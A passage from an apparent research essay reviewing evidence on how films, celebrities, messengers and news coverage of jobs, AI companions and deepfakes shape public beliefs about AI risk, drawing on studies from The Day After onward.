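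*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, with 510 interviews before it and 418 after. Viewers were no more likely to support a freeze on nuclear weapons afterwards, and did not think nuclear war more likely or more terrible. But the share who refused to say whether Ronald Reagan or his possible opponent, Walter Mondale, was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. People had become less willing to link the president with nuclear war, which was not what anti-nuclear activists wanted.

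With samples of that size, chance alone can produce a gap of about six points, so the surveys could have missed small changes. They also started late, since newspapers and television had been discussing the film for weeks by that evening. If this publicity had already worried people, the "before" answers would include the effect.

In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film *The Day After* was broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people's estimates of its likelihood changed. They also thought they were less likely to survive one and felt less able to do anything to prevent it. Many of these changes occurred in both viewers and people who had not watched, and Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the controversy over the film had contributed to them.

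Comparing viewers with non-viewers can give a misleading estimate of a film's effect, because its publicity also reaches people who don't watch the film. Suppose a film and its publicity raise concern by 0.5 points among viewers, and the publicity alone raises it by 0.3 points among everyone else. The comparison would show a difference of only 0.2 points and miss the 0.3-point rise among non-viewers. Steyaert (1985) found in *When Imagination Defies Television* that non-viewers had become more favourable towards nuclear warfare while viewers had not, perhaps because non-viewers had heard the debate without seeing the pictures.

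The viewers were not a random sample either. The dissertation *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch. It found no effect of watching.

Feelings changed more reliably than opinions about policy. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, questioned 370 students eight days before the film was broadcast and ten days after, without telling them what the study was about. Only those who had seen the film became more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of how harmful it would be. Their views on arms control did not change significantly. Nelson and Slem explained that such views also depend on beliefs the film did not address, such as what the Soviet Union wanted. Similarly, a documentary could convince people that AI might escape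 control without changing their view of a treaty to limit it, because they may still doubt that China would comply.

### How quickly the effect faded

Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, measured the mood of 37 volunteers just before and just after they watched *The Day After*. On a standard anxiety scale that runs from 20 to 80, their average rose from 40.9 to 54.7. Seventy-two hours later, the 19 who returned a final questionnaire averaged 42.2, slightly below the average for those same 19 before the film.

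Half the volunteers had dropped out by then, and perhaps the most upset were among them. Daniel and colleagues pointed out that in an earlier study a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had raised anxiety about as much, so even the immediate rise doesn't show that viewers had come to believe a nuclear war was coming.

Daniel and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment and found a return to normal within three days. Nelson and Slem found more anxiety after ten days, but they asked students about nuclear war. These results are compatible, because someone can feel calm and still say, when asked, that nuclear war worries them more than it used to. A researcher who studies an AI film should therefore ask about worry over particular AI threats, because the film's effect on general mood probably fades first.

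The film also changed what people said they would do more than what they did. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people, especially viewers, were more likely to say they would take part in activities against nuclear war. In *Before and the day after*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) examined messages to the White House, Congress and ABC, and contacts with counselling services and antinuclear groups, and found no new movement. Some people phoned that night, but most people's behaviour did not change.

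*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the typical American adult expected nuclear war to destroy everything and did not expect to survive it. In one Pittsburgh survey, people put the chance of such a war in their lifetime at about one in three. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it, partly because they did not think they could make a difference. Voters who now call extinction from AI likely but leave AI off their list of top issues are behaving much the same way.

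*The Day After* changed few opinions, perhaps partly because viewers already knew that nuclear war would be horrific, just as the experts at Harvard already knew Soares's arguments. An AI documentary may surprise more people, though their number shrinks as warnings become common.

### *An Inconvenient Truth*

In *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006), former US vice president Al Gore explains global warming and tells viewers what they can do about it. Jessica Nolan reported in 2010 that watching the film increased people's knowledge and concern and made them more willing to cut their emissions, but that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action.

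In a 2011 study, the economist Grant Jacobsen used sales records rather than questionnaires to measure how *An Inconvenient Truth* affected purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a place that showed it, relative to areas further away. Purchases in the two groups of areas followed similar patterns at other times, so the film probably caused the increase. But few people buy offsets, and there was little evidence that the new buyers bought again a year later.

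In a December 2008 experiment on how the film affected intentions, 274 US students each watched one of four versions of a clip lasting three and a half minutes. Those who saw Gore lecture were 0.8 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to discuss the information with others than those who heard the same words from an unseen narrator. Stronger negative feelings accounted for about a third of the gap. Willingness to look for more information did not differ significantly. The experiment did not include a group that saw no clip, and the researchers did not check whether anyone started a conversation.

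Of the students surveyed, 38% had already seen the whole film. They were no more willing than the others to seek information, discuss it or persuade friends. This hints that the film had little lasting effect on such intentions, but nobody knows how willing those students were before they saw it.

### How to measure an AI documentary properly

Researchers could recruit a few thousand people from the general population before publicity for an AI film begins. Everyone would agree to watch a documentary at home without knowing which one. A random half would get the AI film, and the control group would get an equally long film about something else.

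The first questionnaire should ask how much people have heard about AI risk, so that the film can't influence the answer. It should then ask about likelihood and concern separately for each threat in the film, and for at least one harm the film leaves out, to check whether the film displaces concern about other harms or makes people more negative about AI in general. People should also rank the threats and name the country's most important problems. A factual question about the blackmail experiment would test whether viewers picked up the misconception that Weiss-Blatt feared.

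Researchers should ask the same questions again that evening, then a week, six weeks and six months later. They should preferably do so under another pollster's name and mix in questions on unrelated topics, so that participants are less likely to give the answers they think the researchers want. The researchers could also offer participants a choice that costs them a little money, such as giving part of their payment to a charity, since people can easily say they'll write to a politician and not do it.

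The necessary number of people depends on the smallest effect worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* in answers with standard deviation *s*, each group needs roughly

*n* ≈ 16*s*² / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.2 points on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 1 takes about 400 people in each group. Those people must still be responding at six months, so if half drop out, the study has to start with 800 in each group. Comparing newcomers with people who know the subject well takes several times as many, so the ten experts at Harvard were too few to settle much.

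That design measures the effect on people who will watch whatever they are sent. A film's natural audience is different, and researchers can study it by giving free cinema tickets to a random half of a panel. Not everyone will use a ticket, and some people without one will pay to go. The effect on those who went because of the ticket is then

effect of watching = gap in average answers ÷ gap in share who watched

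If 60% of people with tickets watch the film and 5% of the others do, the difference in viewing rates is 0.55. A difference of 0.11 points in average concern between the two halves then implies an effect of 0.2 points (0.11 divided by 0.55) on people who went because of the ticket. This assumes that getting a ticket did not itself make anyone more worried. The study also needs more people, about 1,300 in each half, because some would have done the same with or without a ticket, which reduces the difference researchers have to detect from 0.2 points to 0.11.

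Neither design measures the effect of the arguments, reviews and news reports that surround a film. In the case of *The Day After*, these may have influenced the public as much as the film itself. Researchers could measure this effect if a distributor released a film and ran its advertising in randomly chosen cities a few months before the rest. The researchers would then survey residents of both sets of cities, whether or not they had seen the film.

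## Celebrities, scientists and insiders as messengers

Soares's audience at Harvard met him as well as hearing his argument, so part of the rise in their estimates may be due to Soares himself. A messenger such as a celebrity can bring an audience that would not otherwise have listened. Scientists and current or former employees of AI companies may also lend a claim credibility, because listeners assume they know the subject. A messenger's politics can signal which side a view belongs to, so some people accept or reject it without weighing the argument.

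A famous senator on a popular podcast could draw attention to an AI risk, make it more credible and send a political signal, all at once. Audience figures can show how many people heard the senator, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers would need an experiment to separate the effect of the senator's credibility from that of the political signal.

### The same text under different names

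To isolate the effect of a source's credibility, researchers give everyone the same text and randomly vary only the name of its source. Comparing real articles can't do this because the text changes too. *AI X-risk in the News*, which reports the Existential Risk Observatory's April 2023 surveys, concludes that items from reputable outlets have more impact. Yet *Time* magazine published both the essay that most increased the average estimated chance of extinction, by Eliezer Yudkowsky (11 percentage points), and one of the two items that increased it least, an essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy (about 4 points). A Fox News video had about as much effect as an article in *The Economist*. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but they give little support to the conclusion that an outlet's reputation matters.

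One experiment with 1,601 Americans kept the text the same while changing the stated author. Participants read AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The researchers told some that a human policy expert wrote them, told others that an expert AI model did, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages shifted opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The label made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed it.

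Brodeur and colleagues ran the closest test of messengers on an AI risk, crediting their paragraphs about AI and the environment to either a scientist or a journalist. The negative paragraph lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 28.4 points on the 200-point scale when credited to a scientist and by 30.4 when credited to a journalist. The positive paragraph raised them by 20.4 points with the scientist and 20.7 with the journalist. The messenger made a significant difference to only one of many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges, and with that many tests one such result could easily be chance.

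The experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two messengers. With about 430 people in each group and a standard deviation of around 60 points, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points. For the negative paragraph, the true difference could be anywhere from 10 points in the journalist's favour to 6 in the scientist's. Even a 10-point difference would be much smaller than the effect of the paragraph itself. But the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. A film star or an AI company might have produced a larger difference.

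In May 2024, Liu, Jiang and colleagues showed 102 students in China fake posts criticising AI from popular accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform (*Expertise and emotion*, 2025). Surprisingly, participants rated AI as more useful and easier to use when the critic seemed to be an expert. This may be because the experts included executives of AI companies and people who regularly recommend AI products, whose profiles could have reminded participants what AI is good for. Each participant also saw posts from both experts and non-experts, which made it easier to guess what the researchers were testing.

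### The Chinese experiment of April 2026

A larger experiment in China compared six sources. Zhang (2026), in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, describes how 635 adults each saw one mock Weibo post about an AI risk, which stayed on screen for 40 seconds. The post came from scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI. It described either a "visible" or an "invisible" risk, which made 12 versions. Participants rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing the post. They also rated how credible the post was and how much they feared AI.

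Including both kinds of risk is useful because people may be able to check visible risks themselves but have to rely on what others tell them about invisible ones. The source might therefore matter more for a threat like loss of control than for one like chatbot mistakes. Zhang published the data in June 2026 with a description of the method but no results, so the experiment is not yet evidence for or against that idea.

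The design limits what the results can show. With about 106 readers per source, Zhang has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between two sources only if it is at least 0.39 standard deviations (4 / √106). Within one kind of risk, with about 53 readers per source, the gap must be at least 0.55, slightly more than the whole effect of the negative paragraph that Brodeur and colleagues tested. Six sources also make 15 pairs to compare, and that many comparisons raise the chance of a false positive unless the analysis corrects for them. The general questions about trust and fear don't measure which threat model readers took from the post.

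### Trust in scientists and insiders

In the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, university AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one respondent in five trusted nobody. The 15% who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. This group's beliefs may be the easiest to change, if newcomers elsewhere are like those at the Harvard talk.

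Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists in 2025, giving them average scores of 2.33 and 2.99 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*. People may somewhat distrust AI scientists and still prefer their advice about AI to anyone else's. But people who say they trust a source may not change their minds after hearing from it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found little strong evidence that warnings from authority figures had increased public interest in regulating AI.

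Insiders often describe things that outsiders can't check, such as what happened inside a laboratory. An experiment about UFOs suggests that how people react to such a claim depends on who speaks next. In the experiment, 287 Americans each watched one of three videos of about nine minutes. In two of them, David Grusch, a former US intelligence officer, said that the government was hiding crashed alien spacecraft. A supporter then commented in one video and a sceptic in the other. The third video was about birds. Belief in alien UFOs and a cover-up rose from 3.83 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale among people who saw the supporter, but did not rise among those who saw the sceptic.

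Grusch's testimony was the same in both videos, so his insider credentials alone were not enough to persuade viewers. The comments differed in content as well as speaker, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of who was speaking. It does suggest that when the news reports warnings from former AI company staff, like those of September 2026, the effect could depend on whether the reports include a rebuttal.

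### How many people celebrities reach

On 12 September 2024, ABC broadcast *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special*. According to ABC's *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'*, the hour-long programme was meant to explain AI to people who knew little about it. Its guests included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Winfrey also interviewed Tristan Harris, who later appeared in *The AI Doc*.

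Few younger adults watched the special. The TV Ratings Guide's *ABC Renew/Cancel Week 2* (2024) gives ratings for it and other programmes. TVLine's *TV Ratings* (2021) gives one for Winfrey's interview with Prince Harry and Meghan, which averaged 17.8 million viewers of all ages. A rating of 1 means about 1% of Americans aged 18 to 49 were watching.

| Broadcast | Date | Rating, ages 18–49 |
|---|---|---|
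| Winfrey's special on AI | September 2024 | 0.18 |
| *Big Brother*, same evening | September 2024 | 0.57 |
| Winfrey's special on weight loss | March 2024 | 0.43 |
| Presidential debate on ABC | September 2024 | 4.22 |
| Winfrey's interview with Harry and Meghan | March 2021 | 2.7 |

The same host drew 15 times the rating with a different subject, so a celebrity doesn't bring the same size of audience to every subject. The ratings leave out people over 49 and anyone who watched on the streaming service Hulu the next day. TheWrap's *ABC Dominates Linear Top 10 With Presidential Debate, Emmys and AI* (2024), which counted households, still ranked the special tenth among the week's traditional television broadcasts, and older viewers may explain why.

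Nobody seems to have surveyed the special's viewers, so its effect on their beliefs is unknown. But its audience was too small to have changed national opinion much directly. If every viewer aged 18 to 49 had raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 6.4 percentage points, the average rise at Harvard, the age group's average would have risen by about 0.01 points (0.0018 × 6.4). Even with the audience for Harry and Meghan, it would have risen by 0.17 points. No ordinary poll could detect either change. A broadcast could have a larger effect if other media repeated its claims, but ratings don't measure that.

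Podcast view counts are harder to interpret. Geoffrey Hinton's interview on *The Diary of a CEO* in June 2025 drew millions of views on YouTube, but one person can account for several views, and a view does not show that someone watched long enough to hear the argument. People who choose a long interview about the dangers of AI may already have heard the warnings.

### Celebrity effects in health and elections

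Celebrities have changed behaviour in other fields. On 14 May 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in *The New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed because she carried a mutation in the BRCA1 gene, which greatly raises the risk of breast cancer. Sunita Desai and Anupam Jena used the insurance records of about 9.5 million American women to measure what happened next. In the 15 working days after the article, the daily rate of BRCA tests rose from 0.71 to 1.13 per 100,000 women. In the same weeks of 2012 it had slipped from 0.58 to 0.55. Subtracting that change gives an effect of

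(1.13 − 0.71) − (0.55 − 0.58) = 0.45 tests per 100,000 women a day

or about 64% of the earlier rate. However, the share of tested women who had a mastectomy within 60 days fell from 10% to 7%, which suggests that many of the additional tests went to women at lower risk. Dina Borzekowski and colleagues surveyed more than 2,500 Americans and found that about three-quarters knew Jolie's story, but fewer than one in ten had the information needed to interpret her risk. Jolie's article spread awareness widely and prompted some women to act, without giving most people an accurate idea of the danger.

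Winfrey's endorsement of Barack Obama in the 2008 Democratic primary is the best-known electoral case. Craig Garthwaite and Timothy Moore compared places where Winfrey's magazine and book club were more and less popular, and estimated that the endorsement brought Obama about a million votes, with a range of uncertainty from roughly 420,000 to 1.6 million. The method assumes that Winfrey's readers didn't favour Obama for some other reason the researchers failed to account for.

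These effects may not transfer to beliefs about AI. A reader of Jolie's article could ask a doctor for a test, and a fan of Winfrey could vote, but someone who fears losing control of AI has no equally simple step to take. Jolie was also describing her own body and decision, whereas an actor who warns about superintelligence has no comparable experience of it. Winfrey recommended one candidate in 2008, but the guests on her AI special had different views, so even a devoted viewer had no single conclusion to adopt.

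### Signalling a political side

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, lists signatories who rarely appear together, including the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Meghan, and Hinton. This mix makes it hard to tie the statement to one political side, and might stop people from rejecting it as the other party's idea.

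Whether it did so is unknown. In a survey the institute released alongside the statement, 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI for now or altogether. But the interviews ended on 5 October, more than two weeks before the statement came out, so the signatories can't have influenced the answers. The number of people who later signed isn't evidence of persuasion either, since many of them may have already agreed.

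An experiment could show the statement to some people without names, to others with Bannon's and Beck's names, and to others with Rice's. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, Toscano and Stone (2026) used five other quotations, all without names. Among voters, 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with the Republican senator Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created.

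These figures measure the appeal of the words alone. Suppose researchers add Hawley's name for a random half of the sample, and agreement rises from 44% to 54% among Republicans but falls from 44% to 34% among Democrats. If the two groups are the same size, overall agreement stays at 44%. Researchers who looked only at that figure would conclude that the name made no difference, even though it had opened a 20-point gap between the parties.

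Toscano and Stone randomly varied a hypothetical candidate's party and position on AI. Trump voters favoured Republicans who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favoured Democrats who did. The experiment shows that a candidate's position on AI can affect voters' support, but it doesn't show how a candidate's party affects people's beliefs about AI.

Other evidence about political signals is correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the US Democrats were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated, for example for safety or to reduce bias. This matches what politicians in those parties say, and the study treats it as a sign that voters follow their leaders. The match could also arise because people choose parties that share their views.

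A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that AI was not a polarised issue in the United States in October 2025, but that Republicans and Democrats differed over whether they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A scientist's warning might therefore seem partisan even when its subject is not. Opinions of AI companies have already diverged. Republicans and Democrats held roughly the same views of these companies in 2024, but Democrats have since become much more hostile and Republicans more favourable, according to an Axios Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026).

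The change followed the arrival of an administration that promotes AI. That timing is consistent with people taking cues from their party, but it doesn't prove that they do. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 US state legislators and debates in three states, lists the participation of particular interest groups as one of four possible triggers of partisan conflict over AI. If that is right, a warning that comes mostly from one party's allies could lose support in the other party even as it reaches more people.

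## Coverage of jobs, AI companions and misinformation

The subject of a warning may matter more than who delivers it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from November 2025, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three co-authors argue that people will press politicians for AI rules because of lost jobs or harm to children, but not because of extinction. Their main evidence is a ranking of messages by how motivating Americans found them, which doesn't show whether coverage of such harms changes beliefs. Researchers have tested that in randomised experiments for job loss and misinformation, but the evidence on AI companions comes mainly from polls and internet searches, which can't show what caused people's concern.

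### Ranking 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 MaxDiff questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages at random and chose the most and least compelling while thinking about actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw a given message about 3.3 times on average, or about 3,500 times across the sample.

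Jobs had the highest average score, and all three messages about children did well. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest. Respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six themes, although according to the abstract it did worst in every demographic group.

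The simplest MaxDiff score is

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

Suppose that 200 people each see the same four messages once.

| Invented message | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will take your job | 80 | 30 | +0.25 |
| Chatbots are harming children | 70 | 30 | +0.20 |
| Deepfakes will swing elections | 30 | 50 | −0.10 |
| AI could end humanity | 20 | 90 | −0.35 |

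The deepfake message, for example, scores (30 − 50) / 200 = −0.10. Every question produces one best and one worst choice, so the four scores add up to zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all four are persuasive.

A message with a low score may therefore still persuade people. The table could look the same whether 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 50% after reading about extinction, or only 6% and 5%. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential messages ineffective with the general public, but their ranking shows only that these messages were less compelling than the others they tested.

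An average can also hide an enthusiastic minority. In the example, 20 people found the extinction message the most compelling of the four. A message that nobody chose as best or worst would score zero, above the extinction message's −0.35. Yet it might attract fewer activists.

The results also depend on which messages were tested. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone said that an AI therapist had made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average score was zero. Each theme had only three messages, so different wording might also have raised or lowered the score for extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the possible messages.

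They also have a stake in the subject. The Seismic Foundation uses media to encourage public action on AI, and the other authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, or the Centre for Future Generations, a policy organisation. But they take extinction risk seriously and hope public pressure will help reduce it, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last.

### Saying and doing

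The biggest weakness in the argument is that people often don't do what they say they would. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy whether they would sign one of three real Change.org petitions about AI and automation. Almost 43% said yes, but when given the link at the end of the survey, only about 3% of the sample signed, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would.

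Just over half of the people who signed chose a petition that balanced support for AI with protection for workers, and 36% chose a pessimistic one. Among people in the control group who only said they would sign, the pessimistic petition was slightly ahead. Messages may therefore rank differently when people state their intentions than when they act.

Concern about jobs could be a particularly poor predictor of political action. In the Seismic team's focus groups, people cared deeply about work but rarely saw the risk to their own jobs as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

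Researchers could show each person one message and count real signatures, but they would need a large sample. If 3% of people sign after one message and 4% after another, researchers would need about 5,400 people per message to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (16 × 0.035 × 0.965 / 0.01²). Testing all 18 messages would take nearly 100,000 people, which helps to explain why campaigners use MaxDiff.

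### Why extinction might leave people unmoved

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for extinction's low score. They admit that they are extending research from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defensive, so that they avoid the subject and cling to what they already believe. The theory alone doesn't explain why messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, since both are reminders of death. Reports of teenage suicides are also about death, and Trippenbach and colleagues think these reports drew unusual public interest. Hoes and Gilardi's participants didn't reject extinction headlines either, and rated AI as more capable of causing such harm after reading them. People might accept that a danger is real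 but avoid dwelling on it, so the theory could explain a reluctance to act better than it explains disbelief.

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by repeated multiplication. Something that doubles every six months is 1,024 times as large after five years, but someone who extends the first six months in a straight line would expect it to be 11 times as large. Readers who make this mistake may find a scenario of rapidly improving AI absurd. The bias is well established and affects even highly educated people. But it is more relevant to a long scenario such as "AI 2027" than to a short message that AI could kill everyone, because readers can understand the short message without estimating growth.

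People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which is called the self-reference effect. Hardly anyone can relate an AI takeover to their own life, but most people have had a job or known a lonely teenager. This explanation seems the most plausible of the three, though the original research was about memory, and remembering a message is different from acting on it.

The message test fits the self-reference theory only loosely. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although many of them have retired. People without children ranked the children theme second. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the older group was worried about the next generation. That may be right, but if concern for other people counts as self-reference, the theory doesn't rule out much.

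They also have to explain *The Day After*, which they consider a success even though few viewers had experienced a nuclear attack. They answer that in 1983 many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. But surveys of the film's audience found few changes in opinion, so it may have influenced viewers less than they suppose.

### AI companions

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Its *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports that 60% were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about it causing mass unemployment. Among parents, 52% would worry if their child made friends with an AI, and about two-thirds if the child had a romantic relationship with one.

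Other pollsters have found more concern about jobs than about relationships, so a three-point lead for relationships in one survey is weak grounds for a campaign. eWeek's *New Poll Finds 7 in 10 Americans Fear AI Job Loss* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. About 66% feared that people would give up human relationships for AI companions, and 77% feared that AI could be used to cause political chaos.

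Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, the same share that was concerned about relationships in Seismic's survey. The figures they cite therefore don't show that concrete harms worry more people than loss of control does. Loss of control seems to rank lower when people have to choose what would make them act.

To see whether news coverage had made a difference, the team looked at worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" peaked when the media reported three deaths linked to chatbots: those of a man in Belgium (reported in April 2023), 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III (October 2024) and 16-year-old Adam Raine (August 2025). Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the reports about Raine, and then rose. Neither the 2023 statement on extinction nor that year's AI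 summit in Britain had produced a comparable rise.

The timing suggests that the reports about Raine made people more interested in regulation, but two earlier deaths had no such effect. Raine's family had also sued, so people may have been following the lawsuit. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so one large peak can make earlier interest look negligible. The data also don't show who is searching or why. Trippenbach and colleagues describe search data as volatile and a limited guide to lasting public interest.

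They explain the response partly by the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. If they are right, reports of a few deaths would make such deaths seem more likely, however rare they are. Participants in their focus groups repeatedly mentioned Setzer and Raine as examples of the worst that could happen. The participants had presumably heard of both through the media, so coverage had at least made them aware of the threat. But the Seismic survey can't show whether coverage also raised concern, because its interviews took place before the reports about Raine and there was no earlier round for comparison.

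### Job-loss forecasts

Experiments provide clearer evidence about jobs. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told some of 2,440 American adults that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group saw no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts, taken together, raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

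Forecasts with earlier dates did not generally make people more worried than those with later dates. In UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more believable. With about 600 people in each group, that effect could also be chance. The overall result still counts against exponential growth bias as the main obstacle, at least for jobs, because people who were told a date did not need to work out how fast AI would improve.

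The way a forecast presents its numbers can matter more than its date. For *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments in China with two versions of the same forecast. In one version, AI would replace 77% of jobs, including jobs in services, manufacturing and agriculture. The other added a figure for each sector (24%, 26% and 27%). The added figures made AI seem less threatening in all seven experiments, although the total was still 77%.

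Wu and colleagues think that readers average the three figures instead of adding them, and so get an impression of about 26%. Readers might also have taken the second version to mean that only 24% of service jobs would go. Either way, the forecast seemed less likely to come true and therefore less threatening. In one experiment, the version with sector figures seemed less threatening even when it predicted a larger total loss. The effect occurred mainly among people who are comfortable with ambiguous information. A journalist who adds a sector breakdown to a frightening forecast may therefore calm some readers without meaning to.

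The experiment by Battiston and colleagues comes closest to testing whether talk of job loss leads to action. In October and November 2024, participants read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, while a control group read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, and the balanced one combined the two. The table gives the changes relative to the control group in percentage points.

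| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to act, but not more willing to sign a petition. It also did not significantly affect how likely they thought they were to lose their own job. People seem to have been thinking about society rather than themselves, which fits poorly with the theory that people care about a harm only when it feels personal.

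The effect on mentions of job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic about AI and work. Like the newcomers at the Harvard talk, they had more to learn from a warning than people who already agreed with it. But participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, so some may just have repeated what they had read.

About two months later, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. With about 750 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference is about five points, so the follow-up would probably have detected an effect of 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of three points. A US presidential election and the fall of the German government also took place between the two surveys. Still, this is one of the few experiments on AI warnings with any follow-up,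 and it found no sign of adoption.

People also learn about AI and work from their jobs. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024), an experiment with 1,041 British adults, found that using generative AI did not make people feel more at risk and gave them a more favourable view of it. Yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. *What is Work For?* (October 2026) found that Americans feel most at risk in the same occupations where early evidence suggests automation might occur. This pattern would be harder to explain if media coverage were the only source of their worry.

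Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. News coverage, layoffs and better AI models may each explain part of that rise.

### Deepfakes and distrust

Coverage of deepfakes could make people worry about misinformation, or make them distrust everything they see, including accurate news. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested both possibilities with 17,199 readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in February and March 2025. A random half took a quiz on telling AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the others took a quiz about where news photographs came from. Readers got 28% of the questions right in the AI quiz and 88% in the other.

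Failing to spot the fakes raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. On the original 0-to-6 scale, concern rose from about 5.5 to about 5.7, or 4% of the scale. Almost everyone was already close to the maximum, so the effect might have been larger among less worried people.

The quiz lowered trust in every outlet and platform in the survey, from TikTok to public television and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. The average fall was only about 0.05 standard deviations, a sixth of the rise in concern it caused.

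Readers who took the AI quiz nevertheless visited the newspaper's website about 2.5% more often in the following days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues suggest that when people find it harder to know what is true, a fairly reliable source becomes more valuable to them even if they trust it a little less. They estimate that the reduction in cancellations was worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper, which employs one of the researchers. News organisations may therefore have a commercial reason to warn readers about deepfakes.

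In February 2026, a follow-up with a different sample found no effect on concern or trust. About 1,260 people answered the question about concern, enough to make an effect as large as the original one very unlikely. Because the sample was different, the follow-up doesn't show exactly how the first readers' concern changed. The experiment also tested a quiz rather than an article, and discovering that you can't recognise a fake may be more alarming than reading that other people can't. Since 94% of participants were subscribers, people who don't rely on a newspaper may not make the extra visits.

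For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke ran an experiment in June 2024 with 1,985 American participants. Some read descriptions of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, for example with deepfakes, and a control group read nothing. The descriptions made people feel less in control of their own lives, but did not significantly change how fair they thought elections were or how much they liked the political parties. In a second experiment, with 4,451 people, party supporters disapproved when they read that their party had used AI deceptively, but did not like the party any less.

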